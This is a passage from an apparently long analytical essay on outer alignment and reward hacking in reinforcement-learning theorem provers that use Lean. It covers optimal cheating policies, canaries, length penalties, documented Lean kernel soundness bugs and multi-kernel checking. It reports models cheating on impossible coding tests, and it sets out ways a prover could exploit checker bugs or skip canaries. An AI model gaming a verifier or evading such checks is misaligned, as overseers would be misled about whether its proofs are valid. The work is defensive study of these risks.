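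Turner advises using the reward to shape the model and then discarding it, as a sculptor might discard a chisel. A laboratory that trains a prover can't easily do this, because it also needs to check the finished prover's work, and will probably use the same checker that supplied the reward. A bug in that checker is then a fault whatever effect it had on the model during training. Critics can describe the fault without the word "outer" by calling the kernel unsound. This is more precise than "outer misaligned", and an engineer can tell from it what to repair. But it leaves open whether a model that pursued the reward as hard as it could would be safe, which anyone following Christiano's plan needs to know.

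### Questions in place of verdicts

Shah and Turner would not grade the four cases as pass or fail. Their approach leads to questions about what the prover learned and what it knows.

If the checker is sound and the statements are faithful (case 1), the rewards reinforce only the writing of valid proofs. Every attempt at a statement that has no proof earns 0, so the rewards don't train the model either to admit failure or to bluff, and an engineer would have to test separately which it does.

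In case 2, the model never triggered the bug, so there are no bad rewards to correct. Shah's quiz suggests asking whether the model failed to notice the bug or noticed it and did not reveal it. The rewards are the same either way, so answering this would require further tests or examining the model's internals.

On Turner's view, the timing and size of the bad rewards matter in case 3. One exploit late in training, among 28 honest proofs of the same theorem, would probably change little. Dozens of exploits near the start, on theorems where every honest attempt failed, could shape everything the model learned afterwards. An engineer could repair the kernel, plant a different bug in a test copy, and see whether the trained prover uses the new bug.

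In case 4, the prover may detect that the hypothesis is impossible while the person who typed the inequality backwards hasn't noticed the mistake. Lean's verdict doesn't include that information, so the laboratory could have the prover report any hypothesis that can never hold.

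## Must an optimal prover cheat?

A buggy checker fails Hubinger's definition if even one optimal policy exploits the bug. Whether every optimal policy must exploit it depends on which statements the prover receives, and we can work out the answer with arithmetic.

The question comes up only if the verifier is inexact. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that a bug in older versions of Lean let through at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, so it is fair to assume a bug and see what follows, even though *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the verifier in mathematics and code as exact.

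### Three provers and one bug

Suppose a short text gets the checker to accept any statement at all. In the training set, 90% of the statements are faithful and have proofs short enough for the model to write. Another 4% are false, 3% are vacuous, and 3% are true but have no proof within the limit on output length. Three provers respond to them differently:

| Statements | Share | Honest prover | Sparing cheat | Constant cheat |
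|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and provable | 90% | Valid proof | Valid proof | Exploit |
| False | 4% | Fails | Exploit | Exploit |
| Vacuous | 3% | Valid proof | Valid proof | Exploit |
| True, but every proof is too long | 3% | Fails | Exploit | Exploit |
| **Average reward** | | **0.93** | **1** | **1** |

No policy can score above 1, and a policy scores 1 only if the checker accepts its answer to every statement. But 7% of the statements have no valid proof that the model could submit, so any accepted answer to them is an exploit. Every optimal policy therefore cheats on at least 7% of the training set, and the honest prover isn't optimal. The vacuous statements don't count toward this 7%, since they have valid proofs.

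The exact percentages hardly matter, because even with one false statement in a million, the honest prover would score 0.999999, which is still below the optimum. The task matters more. AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, and if a valid disproof also earns 1, an optimal prover no longer has to cheat on the false statements. The honest prover then scores 0.97, assuming the disproofs are short enough, and falls short only on the 3% of statements whose proofs are too long.

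If we keep only the faithful, provable statements, all three provers score 1. The sparing cheat never needs the bug, so it behaves like the honest prover on this training set. A policy no longer has to cheat to be optimal, but nothing discourages cheating. With 1,000 theorems, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose between a valid proof and an exploit for each one. All of them score 1, and only one uses only valid proofs.

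### All optimal policies, or some of them

On the filtered training set, some optimal policies are honest, but not all. Hubinger's definition requires all of them to be, and *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, the post that sets out its later version, explains why. Hubinger wants to be able to infer that a model is intent aligned from the facts that its objective is outer aligned and that the goal it appears to pursue matches that objective. This inference works only if outer alignment guarantees that whichever optimal model training produces is intent aligned. If only some optimal provers are honest, a laboratory that has an optimal prover still doesn't know whether that prover is honest.

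The version with "some" is also very easy to satisfy, since even a checker that accepted every text would pass. But this weaker version does separate the full training set, where the reward penalizes honesty, from the filtered set, where it does not, and an engineer would want to distinguish the two. A laboratory can get from the full set to the filtered one by removing statements, without changing the checker.

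Filtering helps less under Hubinger's own reading, which also counts the statements users submit after training. Some users will submit false conjectures. Once one does, no honest policy is optimal, because an honest prover has to give up on that conjecture and a cheating one doesn't.

### A cost for length

A small change to the reward can break a tie between honest and cheating provers. Suppose the laboratory prefers short proofs and subtracts a length penalty, averaging 0.10 for an honest proof and 0.02 for the exploit. On the filtered training set, the honest prover then scores 0.90 and the constant cheat scores 0.98, so even the weaker claim that some optimal policies are honest is false.

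Cheating on every theorem isn't necessarily the best policy, though. Suppose the penalty for an honest proof is 0.01 on half the theorems and 0.19 on the other half, so the average is still 0.10. The best policy then proves the easy half honestly and cheats on the rest, for a score of 0.985. It cheats on the theorems whose honest proofs are long, which are likely the ones for which someone most wanted a real proof.

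Making the length penalty smaller would not change which policy is optimal, and it may not change training much either. Suppose Lean accepts all 32 attempts at a theorem, of which 16 are honest proofs and 16 are exploits. Without a length penalty, GRPO gives every attempt a weight of zero. If the penalty lowers the honest proofs' scores to 0.90 and the exploits' to 0.98, the mean is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the exploits get +1 and the honest proofs get −1. A gap of 0.0001 would produce the same weights, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

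### Canaries

In the 2025 forum thread on more robust training, GasStationManager suggested adding canaries (statements known to be false) to the training set. If the checker accepts a "proof" of one, the laboratory learns that the checker is faulty. A variant includes both a statement and its negation. They can't both have valid proofs, so nobody needs to know in advance which one is false.

GasStationManager proposed canaries as an alarm. A laboratory could also build them into the reward by subtracting 1 point whenever the checker accepts a proof of a canary. If 95% of the training set is provable and 5% is canaries, the honest prover scores 0.95 and the constant cheat scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. But a cheat that recognizes canaries can skip them and use the bug on every other problem, which also earns 0.95. So canaries make indiscriminate cheating suboptimal, but not all optimal policies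 are honest.

Recognizing false statements is part of a prover's ordinary work. One prompt in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) requires the model to finish by declaring the theorem provable or unprovable. A cheating prover that spots 90% of the canaries scores 0.945, only 0.005 less than the honest prover. GasStationManager raised a related worry that a lab discarding every model caught by a canary might be left with models that had "evolved" to avoid the traps.

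Length costs weaken canaries further. With the costs above, the honest prover scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and the constant cheat scores 0.95 × 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.881. The penalty per canary would have to exceed 1.52 for the honest prover to score higher, but GRPO would mostly cancel the increase. If one attempt in 32 exploits a canary, it gets a weight of −5.6 whether the penalty is 1 or 100, and if all 32 do, every weight is zero. Adding more canaries would work better than raising the penalty.

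The variant with negations also has a loophole. A cheating prover could follow a simple rule, such as using the bug only on the statement in each pair that doesn't begin with "not". The checker would never accept both statements, and the prover would earn a point per pair without knowing which statement was true. The laboratory could make this harder by rewriting the negations, for example by turning "not every number has this property" into "some number lacks this property".

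Whoever writes the canaries also has to make sure that they are false, and vacuous statements are true whatever their conclusion. The four-squares theorem with the reversed inequality has a hypothesis that can't hold, so changing its conclusion to something absurd doesn't make it false. If it were used as a canary, an honest prover would prove it and be penalized.

Jason Rute, replying to GasStationManager, thought that competitions for automated provers already began with a soundness check of this sort, but expected it to be harder with language models because a model may not try to prove something blatantly false, yet cheat on a less obviously false statement. Rute also questioned whether bugs are inevitable, since experts can inspect a small checker closely and compare it with others. GasStationManager answered that some users need to trust more than a small kernel, for instance when they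 want guarantees about a compiled program.

Rute's point about blatant falsehoods matters for the alarm as well as the penalty. In a run of 8.2 million attempts with 5% canaries, the canaries would receive about 410,000 attempts. A prover that used the bug once in every thousand attempts would set off about 410 alarms, and one that used it once in ten million would probably set off none. Both figures assume that the prover cheats on canaries as often as on other statements, which Rute doubted.

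Coding tasks offer some evidence on how models behave when they can't pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for coding tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions, and told models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks drawn from real software projects, but only 2.9% of the altered short programming puzzles. On another version of the software tasks, letting models stop and flag a problem for a human cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. These were tests of finished models, not training runs, but they suggest giving a prover some way to report that a statement looks false.

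The honest prover and a cheat that recognizes canaries differ only in what they do when an honest proof is available, and canaries can't test that. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests for this kind of cheating in agents that use software tools. *EvilGenie* (2025) found some cheating on solvable programming problems and calls it "arguably more concerning" than cheating on impossible ones. To look for such cheating in a prover, someone has to examine accepted proofs of true theorems.

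GasStationManager tried using language models as the examiners. Both o3 and Claude Opus 4 found the faulty line in a bogus proof by DeepSeek-Prover-V2. But they also rejected another proof that had passed the checkers, because they couldn't follow its compressed steps.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that some outside check of this kind is necessary. The verifier gives the same rewards whether or not some accepted answers are wrong, so any alarm that relies only on the training record must go off equally often in both cases. In the paper's digit-replacement experiment, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers by the end of ordinary GRPO, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct. When training also used correctness labels for a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct. Canaries are an easy source of such labels, but only for false statements. A second kernel could supply labels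 for proofs of true statements.

### When a higher score can never mean fewer valid proofs

Since a model may never reach the optimum, one could instead ask whether *any* improvement in the reward might make the prover worse. This is the question behind the definition of hacking by Skalse and colleagues. Let V(π) be the true reward, here the average probability that policy π gives a valid proof. J and V are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

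J(π′) > J(π) and V(π′) < V(π).

A reward is hackable if it can rank a worse result above a better one, and unhackable otherwise. In one of the paper's examples, a person wants three rooms cleaned and cares about them equally. A robot that earns points only for the attic will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, so its reward is hackable. If the robot earns points for the attic and the bedroom, its reward never ranks a worse result above a better one, so it is unhackable.

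The robot in this example either cleans a room or doesn't, but the main theorem also covers policies that can act at random. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, meaning roughly that one can start from some policy and shift its probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving the set. Then two rewards that are unhackable and not constant on the set must rank all its policies in the same order.

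For a single theorem, let a be the probability that the prover gives a valid proof and b the probability that it gives an exploit, so that J = a + b and V = a. On a graph with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis, policies with equal J lie on sloping lines and policies with equal V lie on vertical ones. Because the lines cross, there is always a direction that raises J and lowers V, such as reducing a by 0.01 while increasing b by 0.02. This would be impossible only if the lines were parallel and J and V ranked policies in the same order.

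So one exploit on one theorem makes a checker hackable, even if the model never finds it. If the designers want valid proofs, the reward passes in case 1 and fails in cases 2 and 3. It also passes in case 4, unless the designers see no value in a proof of the vacuous statement. A prover could then earn more reward by getting much better at proving that statement while getting slightly worse at a theorem the designers want.

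Skalse and colleagues show that ignoring weak provers and considering only those close to the optimum doesn't help, because the near-optimal policies also contain an open set. For example, a prover that gives valid proofs 95% of the time and exploits 1% of the time scores 0.96, while one that gives valid proofs 50% of the time and exploits 47% of the time scores 0.97.

The condition is so strict that even a checker with no bugs can fail it. Suppose Lean rejects long proofs because it runs out of time. One prover gives short valid proofs 30% of the time and long ones 50% of the time, and another gives short ones 40% of the time and long ones 10%. The second scores higher, 0.40 to 0.30, but gives valid proofs only 50% of the time, compared with 80% for the first. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and that failing to reward good behavior is usually less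 of a concern than rewarding bad behavior. They also stress that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They recommend using learned rewards to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before using it. That advice seems reasonable for proof checkers too.

The theorem does not apply to a finite list of policies. For such a list, Skalse and colleagues proved that every true reward has some proxy that can't be hacked and is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs one more condition. The policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, must not all lie on a single line. Along a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay constant, so a proxy can't partly agree with the true reward.

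If provers always give the same answer to a given theorem and there is only one theorem, the possible answers are a valid proof, an exploit and a failure. The checker ranks the first two equally, above failure, while V ranks the last two equally, below a valid proof. The checker and V never rank two answers in opposite orders, so even a buggy checker is unhackable here. With two theorems, a buggy checker is hackable, because a prover that proves one and fails the other has J = V = 0.5, while a prover that exploits both has J = 1 and V = 0. A laboratory choosing among a dozen saved models could rerun their proofs through a second kernel to see whether the original scores put any of the models in the wrong order.

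*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which studies agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment, also introduces a tolerance ε and counts a disagreement only if both gaps exceed it. The same tolerance is useful for a checker that accepts every valid proof. J then exceeds V by exactly the exploit rate, so if J rises by more than ε while V falls by more than ε, the exploit rate must have risen by more than 2ε. With ε = 0.01, two provers can disagree that much only if their exploit rates differ by more than two percentage points. The tolerance turns an all-or-nothing condition into one that a laboratory could monitor, if it can recognize exploits.

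### Comparing the optimum with where training began

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the condition for unhackability too restrictive because few practical rewards could meet it. They judge a reward relative to a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward on what the base policy does. Such a proxy is hackable if *some* policy that is optimal for it has a lower true reward than the base policy.

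Their examples include a simulated road on which a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short travel times when people drive normally. But a policy trained to maximize it blocked the on-ramps, so cars already on the highway could go faster while others waited indefinitely.

In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) explained that the base policy can represent the behavior designers had in mind when they chose the reward. For a proof checker, that could be the behavior of people honestly trying to prove things. Acceptance almost always matches validity on their work, but this is little evidence that the two match on texts no honest person would write.

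Suppose a base policy gives valid proofs 40% of the time, fails 60% of the time and never writes the exploit. Its correlation is 1. On the filtered training set, the constant cheat is optimal and has V = 0, below the base policy's 0.40, so the reward is hackable. On the full training set, the sparing cheat has V = 0.93. An optimal prover can't avoid some cheating there, but this doesn't count as hacking under the definition because the prover is still much better than the base policy. The reward is still hackable, but only because the constant cheat is also optimal. A reward is unhackable only if every optimal policy is at least as good as the base policy, so the definition is as sensitive to ties as Hubinger's.

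Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If π writes only texts that the base policy π₀ might write, then

(V(π) − V(π₀))/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · [(J(π) − J(π₀))/σ_J − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Here σ_V and σ_J are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, and χ² measures how far π has moved from that policy. It equals the average ratio of π's probability to π₀'s, taken over what π writes, minus 1. If the base policy never writes the exploit, r = 1 and the last term vanishes, so any gain in J is matched by a gain in V. But the guarantee doesn't cover a policy that uses the exploit. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and their method has the same limit. The correlation doesn't constrain the true reward on outputs the base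 policy never produces, so the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad.

Language models give almost every text some probability, so suppose instead that the base policy writes the exploit one time in a billion. The constant cheat on a single theorem then raises J from 0.40 to 1, or by 1.22 standard deviations. 1 − r² is only about 4.2 billionths, but χ² is about a billion, so the square root of their product is 2.04. The guarantee therefore allows V to fall by 0.82 standard deviations, which is 0.40, and V does fall by that much, to zero. A rarer exploit would not change this, because χ² grows as fast as 1 − r² shrinks.

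The theorem also suggests a remedy, which is to maximize J − λ√χ², with λ = σ_J√(1 − r²). In the example, the constant cheat now scores 0. An honest prover, which gives only valid proofs in the proportions in which the base policy writes them, scores 0.99996, so the penalty breaks the tie in its favor. KL divergence, the more common penalty, also favors the honest prover but grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. It is about 21 for the cheat and 0.9 for the honest prover, whereas χ² is about a billion for the cheat and 1.5 for the honest prover.

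The remedy is weakest on hard theorems. If the base policy's chance of writing a valid proof is also one in a billion, the honest prover and the cheat both score 0, because an original proof departs from the base policy as much as an exploit does. Setting λ also requires an estimate of r, which a laboratory can't get from the checker's verdicts alone. Another option is to repair the proxy, which for a prover would most directly mean fixing the bug. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proposes correcting the proxy with feedback, and proves that the repaired reward is not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense.

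## Is the reward the logic, the kernel or the whole checking program?

A laboratory can work around a bug in its checker with canaries or penalties, but fixing it is the most direct remedy. Lean's developers had to fix bugs repeatedly in 2026, as people working with AI models found ways to make Lean accept false theorems. The bugs were in different parts of the system, and whether a particular bug makes the reward outer misaligned depends on which part "the reward" refers to.

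### Four layers

At least four things could count as the reward:

- the logic, meaning the rules that settle whether a proof is valid;
- the kernel, the program that applies those rules to a finished proof term;
- the whole checking program, which adds the elaborator, the file formats and the scripts that turn the kernel's verdict into a score;
- the machine that runs this program, including its memory, its processor and the software underneath Lean.

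The relation valid(s, p) depends only on the logic, while accepts(s, p) depends on everything that runs.

People don't always agree on which layer is at fault. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, January 2026) contains a short bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Code in the file gave the kernel a number that was corrupted in memory, and the kernel's fast arithmetic then gave contradictory answers about the number's size. The proof passed two checking tools, lean4checker and SafeVerify, and `#print axioms` listed nothing suspicious.

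GasStationManager, who maintains SafeVerify, thought that either the kernel had a bug that needed fixing or damaged input was beyond the kernel's responsibility. Henrik Böving, the developer of Comparator, defended the kernel. It is designed on the assumption that Lean's own constructors produced all its input, and it takes shortcuts for speed on the assumption that its user means well. Böving thought that its weaknesses against a hostile user were systemic and probably unfixable, which is why separate checkers exist. Within six hours, GasStationManager had changed SafeVerify to catch the trick. If the fault lies in whatever people correct when something goes wrong, it was in the checking program here, not in the kernel.

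The definitions of outer alignment judge different layers:

- Hubinger's definition takes an objective as given, so in principle it could judge any of them. If the objective is the logic, every optimal policy proves every provable statement validly, and even a checker with a bug passes the validity standard. But a laboratory can only score a model by running a program, and a policy that is optimal for the logic may not be optimal for that program. To describe the policies that training pushes toward, the definition has to judge the whole program on the machine that runs it.
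- The definitions based on feedback judge the scores that the machine actually returned. If a memory error turned one rejection into an acceptance, the log contains a bad reward, even if the kernel's source code is perfect.
- The intent-based definition judges the logic and the formal statements, then asks separately whether the code follows them. Hanson's example shows that the separate question has to cover the whole checking program, since a kernel can do everything its developers promise and still receive input that they never promised to handle.

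Even the logic is slightly unclear in some corner cases. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests proof checkers for Lean, includes 30 cases in which a checker may either accept or reject. This is partly because Lean's test for whether two expressions are equal is incomplete. It can confirm that A equals B and that B equals C but miss that A equals C, so two careful programmers can write kernels that disagree. None of the 30 cases is known to let a false theorem through. Still, there is no agreed answer to whether those proofs are "valid in Lean's logic", which is awkward for a definition that treats the logic as fixed.

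### Eight bugs in eight weeks

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, with expert help, found seven proofs of False in Rocq, another widely used proof assistant, and none in Lean's official kernel. The failure to find one in Lean was only weak evidence that its kernel was sound, as events that summer showed.

| Date | Lean version | New soundness bugs fixed | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 22 | 4.32.1 | 1 | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol |
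| July 28 | 4.32.2 | 1 | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance |
| August 10 | 4.33.0 | 3, and 1 possible | No finder named |
| September 14 | 4.34.0 | 3 | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models |

The July 22 bug could make the kernel accept any theorem. But according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting it required hostile code in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had more direct ways to cheat. The July 28 bug, number 14576, was more serious because it also affected people who used Comparator.

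The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists 12 changes to the kernel and related code. Five fix confirmed soundness bugs, including the two from July. Of the three new bugs, two were in the kernel and one was in Lean's module system. Only one of the three could get past Comparator, and only if the user hadn't turned on a second kernel.

The three September bugs, which the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes, all needed deliberately constructed input:

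- The kernel stored the results of earlier equality checks in a way that made later answers depend on the order of the questions. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits from this.
- A function that should have rejected certain malformed terms answered "no" instead, and the kernel then skipped a safety check.
- A counter that tracks how many references point to an object in memory could overflow and wrap around. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could turn this into a proof of False.

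Because of the counter bug, the same text could earn 1 on a machine with enough free memory and 0 on a smaller one, so the reward depends on the machine as well as the two texts in R(s, p). The same release also blocks builds with old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in those versions could make Lean unsound in rare cases.

People found other faults outside the kernel. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* used random testing on a verified compression program and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the code that supports every compiled Lean program. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* used a string operation whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition for one extreme input. This mattered because Lean can run compiled code to settle a calculation.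 The editor showed its usual check marks next to the "proof", but `#print axioms` listed an extra axiom, because relying on compiled code means trusting the compiler. A training script that checks the axioms would therefore reject this proof.

Two years earlier, *Lean4Lean* (2024) had argued that soundness bugs usually occur where the developers never considered that anything could go wrong, so ordinary tests tend to miss them. People can now use models to search those places with little effort. The eight bugs therefore probably reflect how hard people were looking more than any decline in Lean's quality.

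Each fix improves the reward only for laboratories that install it, and researchers often keep one version of Lean for years so that their results stay comparable. Version 4.28.0 of the official kernel still accepts the test proofs in the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* and *Test "nested-unused-param"*, which come from the first September bug and bug 14576 respectively. A laboratory that trains with that version has a checker with published ways to prove False, which a language model could have read during pretraining.

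### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25, Kumar published a Lean file that appeared to disprove the conjecture and contained no `sorry`.

skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean developers' account of what happened next. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a small proof of False and reported it. The developers posted a fix an hour later.

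The error was in how the kernel handled new data types that refer to themselves inside other types. To check such a definition, the kernel first rewrote it in a simpler form. The rewriting could drop parts of the original, and the kernel never checked those parts, so they could be invalid. Ordinary Lean source code could not exploit this because the elaborator checks those parts earlier. An attacker had to write a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel.

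Nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, checked the parts that the official kernel missed. But it had an unrelated bug. When an expression picked out one component of a structure, Nanoda didn't check which structure the expression named. Nanoda therefore wrongly accepted the part of Kumar's proof that the official kernel missed, and the proof passed both. Jeremy Chen had reported the Nanoda bug, and the fix came out a week before the Lean bug was reported, so only people with an older version of Nanoda were exposed.

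In this episode, a pipeline with two independently written kernels accepted a text that was not a proof, which is enough for the pipeline to fail Hubinger's definition. No model was being trained or rewarded, so a definition based on feedback doesn't apply, and the episode doesn't show that reinforcement learning leads provers to kernel bugs. For the intent-based definition, what matters is the developers' judgment that this was an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory.

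Accounts differ on how the bug was found. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) credits Kumar with the discovery, and the developers' postmortem adds that Kumar produced the file with AI assistance. Kumar thought it was a coincidence that the two bugs were found so close together but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the Nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had become strong enough to find such bugs. Others have described the bug as Kumar's own find and said Kumar used it to publicize a company. If a model found the bug, a strong prover in training might be able to find one too, so it would help to know how much of the work was Kumar's.

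Switching to another proof assistant would not solve the problem. People have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other systems, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out.

### What Comparator can and can't stop

The Lean Language Reference describes a series of increasingly strict checks. The weakest, looking for the check marks in the editor, protects against honest mistakes. The next is to list the axioms. The third, lean4checker, runs the stored proofs through the kernel again but assumes that the stored files are well formed. The manual recommends the strictest, Comparator, for proof competitions with large rewards and for "unaligned AI".

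To use Comparator, someone writes a challenge file containing the statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof, and the prover submits a solution file. Comparator builds the solution in the sandbox, exports the result in a plain format and checks it outside the sandbox, where code from the submission can no longer run. It compares the statements and all the definitions behind them with those in the challenge file, and it rejects any proof that uses an axiom outside a permitted list.

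The export step defeated Hanson's trick. Comparator wrote out the damaged number as an ordinary number, so the proof no longer worked. Bug 14576 survived the export because the bad definition was still bad in the exported file.

A second kernel would have caught most of the summer's bugs, but users have to turn it on. The sample configuration for Comparator on Reservoir, Lean's package index, has the Nanoda kernel switched off. According to the current manual, users should choose the `--paranoid` option, which checks the proof with several kernels, whenever a proof might be malicious.

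Speed doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle to adding a second checker. In the Arena's late November results, the official kernel took 33.7 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and the fastest checker took 63 seconds. A laboratory that already runs the official kernel on millions of proofs could add a fast checker for a few percent more checking time, although exporting the proofs would take extra time.

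It is harder to know whether a second kernel is really independent. *Lean4Lean* presented its checker, lean4lean, as an independent reimplementation. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes the checker as derived directly from the official kernel and "not really an independent implementation". Bug 14576 supports the Arena's description, because lean4lean had copied the official kernel's faulty method. But Nanoda may not always be the better choice. It also accepted the bogus proof based on the second September bug, which the developers believe lean4lean did not share.

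### Checkers with a proof of their own

A verified checker comes with a mathematical proof that its code accepts only what the logic allows. Kumar's company uses one called Candle, which Kumar helped write. Candle checks proofs in higher-order logic, a simpler system than Lean's, so it can't check Lean proofs directly. To use it, a laboratory would have to train a prover in a different language, with a smaller library to build on.

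For Lean itself, *Lean4Lean* began proving a kernel correct. The proof was still incomplete when bug 14576 was discovered. The bug was in self-referring data types, which were among the last parts left to verify. Lean now also comes with two kernels that the manual calls verified, con-leche and con-ron.

In the Arena's tests, these two accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs, but they declined to judge three of them and six of the 150 valid proofs. A laboratory has to decide how to reward a proof that they decline to judge. If it treats the refusal as a rejection, some valid proofs get no reward. If it uses the official kernel's verdict instead, a policy could write its exploits in the style that the verified kernel declines.

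Verification also leaves some things to be taken on trust. If Lean checked the proof that a checker is correct, a bug in Lean could have let a mistake through. This seems unlikely if the people who wrote the proof were honest, since only strange input triggers the known bugs. A more practical concern is that the proof covers the checker's code but not everything that runs it. Con-leche is written in Lean and relies on Lean's runtime, where the counter overflowed in September. Con-ron is written in Rust and doesn't use that runtime, but both checkers still depend on the processor working correctly.

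### Several kernels, or several bugs?

Suppose a laboratory rewards a proof only if all of its n kernels accept it. Write Aᵢ(s) for the set of texts that kernel i accepts for statement s. The pipeline then accepts

A(s) = A₁(s) ∩ A₂(s) ∩ … ∩ Aₙ(s).

The best argument for requiring several kernels to accept a proof is that the group accepts only valid proofs if at least one kernel does, and nobody needs to know which one. An optimal policy can cheat only if every kernel accepts the same invalid proof.

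A false proof may not pass every kernel even if every kernel has a bug. If one kernel mishandles large numbers and another mishandles data types, an exploit for either may fail in the other. The Collatz proof passed both kernels because a bug made the official kernel ignore the exact place where Nanoda's bug could be exploited. The reward fails Hubinger's definition if even one such combination exists, however hard it is to find, so adding kernels changes the verdict only if it leaves no exploit.

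Difficulty matters a lot in training, though. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance per attempt of fooling the official kernel, and the same chance of fooling a second. In a run of 8.2 million attempts, the official kernel alone would reward about eight exploits. If the two chances are independent, the probability that any attempt in the run fools both kernels is only about one in 120,000. A text that fools only one kernel earns 0, the same as nonsense, so training doesn't lead the model step by step toward fooling both, unless the laboratory began with one kernel and added the other after the model had learned to fool the first.

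This argument depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose each kernel has a 10% chance of containing a bug that some particular exploit could use, and there is also a 1% chance of a mistake that all of them share. The risk that the exploit gets past every kernel is about 2% with two kernels and about 1% with five, and adding more kernels of the same sort cannot bring it below 1%. Shared mistakes are plausible because programmers copy each other's methods and read the same descriptions of the logic. The Arena listed 36 checkers in November, but several were variants of one another.

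Of those 36 checkers, 27 accepted none of the invalid test proofs, and the other nine accepted between one and six. These are good results on known tricks, many of which people added to the tests only after someone found a bug. They provide less evidence about tricks nobody has found yet.

Requiring every kernel to agree also causes more valid proofs to be rejected. Lean4lean wrongly rejected seven of the Arena's 150 valid proofs, including a large development about fluid equations. A laboratory could limit this harm by recording disagreements between kernels as well as scoring them. If one kernel accepts a text and another rejects it, either the text is a valid proof that the second can't handle or the first wrongly accepts an invalid one. Both cases are worth having a person review.

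### A bet on 48 hours

In 2026 two specialists in formal verification, one with a background in security and one who writes programs that extend Lean, publicly bet $256, payable to the winner's chosen charity. They bet on whether, within a year, someone will publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator and whose flaw goes unnoticed through at least 48 hours of discussion, with at least two experienced Lean programmers examining it. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

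The security specialist is betting that this will happen. Theorem proving is an attractive domain for reinforcement learning, investors are putting large sums into it, and reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. It may already have happened, since the specialist thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of its Lean bugs deliberately or found some because a model in training was exploiting them. According to the release notes, adversarial testing found the September bugs. The specialist also points out that attackers have corrupted memory by exploiting the physics of computer chips, and that people are bad at spotting well-disguised malicious code.

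The Lean programmer agrees with much of this and expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts would probably notice. Lean gives them many ways to inspect a proof, and an exploit that gets past the kernel will usually look wrong when inspected another way. The malformed definition in the Collatz file, for example, causes an error if someone writes it out as ordinary source code. Programs that interfere with Lean's internals also have to call a fairly small set of distinctive functions, which reviewers can search for. Comparator's exported file contains no executable code, so experts can examine it safely.

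The security specialist would not have won the bet with the Collatz file, because both Claude and the people who examined it could see the cheat. The Lean programmer worries most about a small exploit inside an enormous proof. Models can produce 100 million lines of code, and nobody will read them all.

The two disagree about whether people would catch an exploit, and neither expects Lean to be free of them. Both could call the reward misaligned by Hubinger's definition and still make the bet. The bet's outcome alone won't show which layer failed, because a wrong statement counts as much as a kernel bug.

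Expecting 48 hours of expert attention is unrealistic in training. A famous conjecture might get that much, but in a run with millions of attempts, people could read only a tiny sample. The Lean programmer's methods would help in training only if a laboratory automated them, for instance with a script that writes every new definition back out as source code and flags the ones that cause errors. If the laboratory also withheld the reward from flagged proofs, the script would become part of the checking program, and an optimal policy would have to get past it too.

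## Do valid proofs of badly written statements count against the reward?

Several kernels and a strict checking program can stop bogus proofs from earning points, but they don't help when the proof is valid and the statement is wrong. People call such a statement a misformalization. In the forum thread *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), Boris Alexeev, who uses AI to formalize open problems, called misformalization the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

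### Three kinds of bad statement

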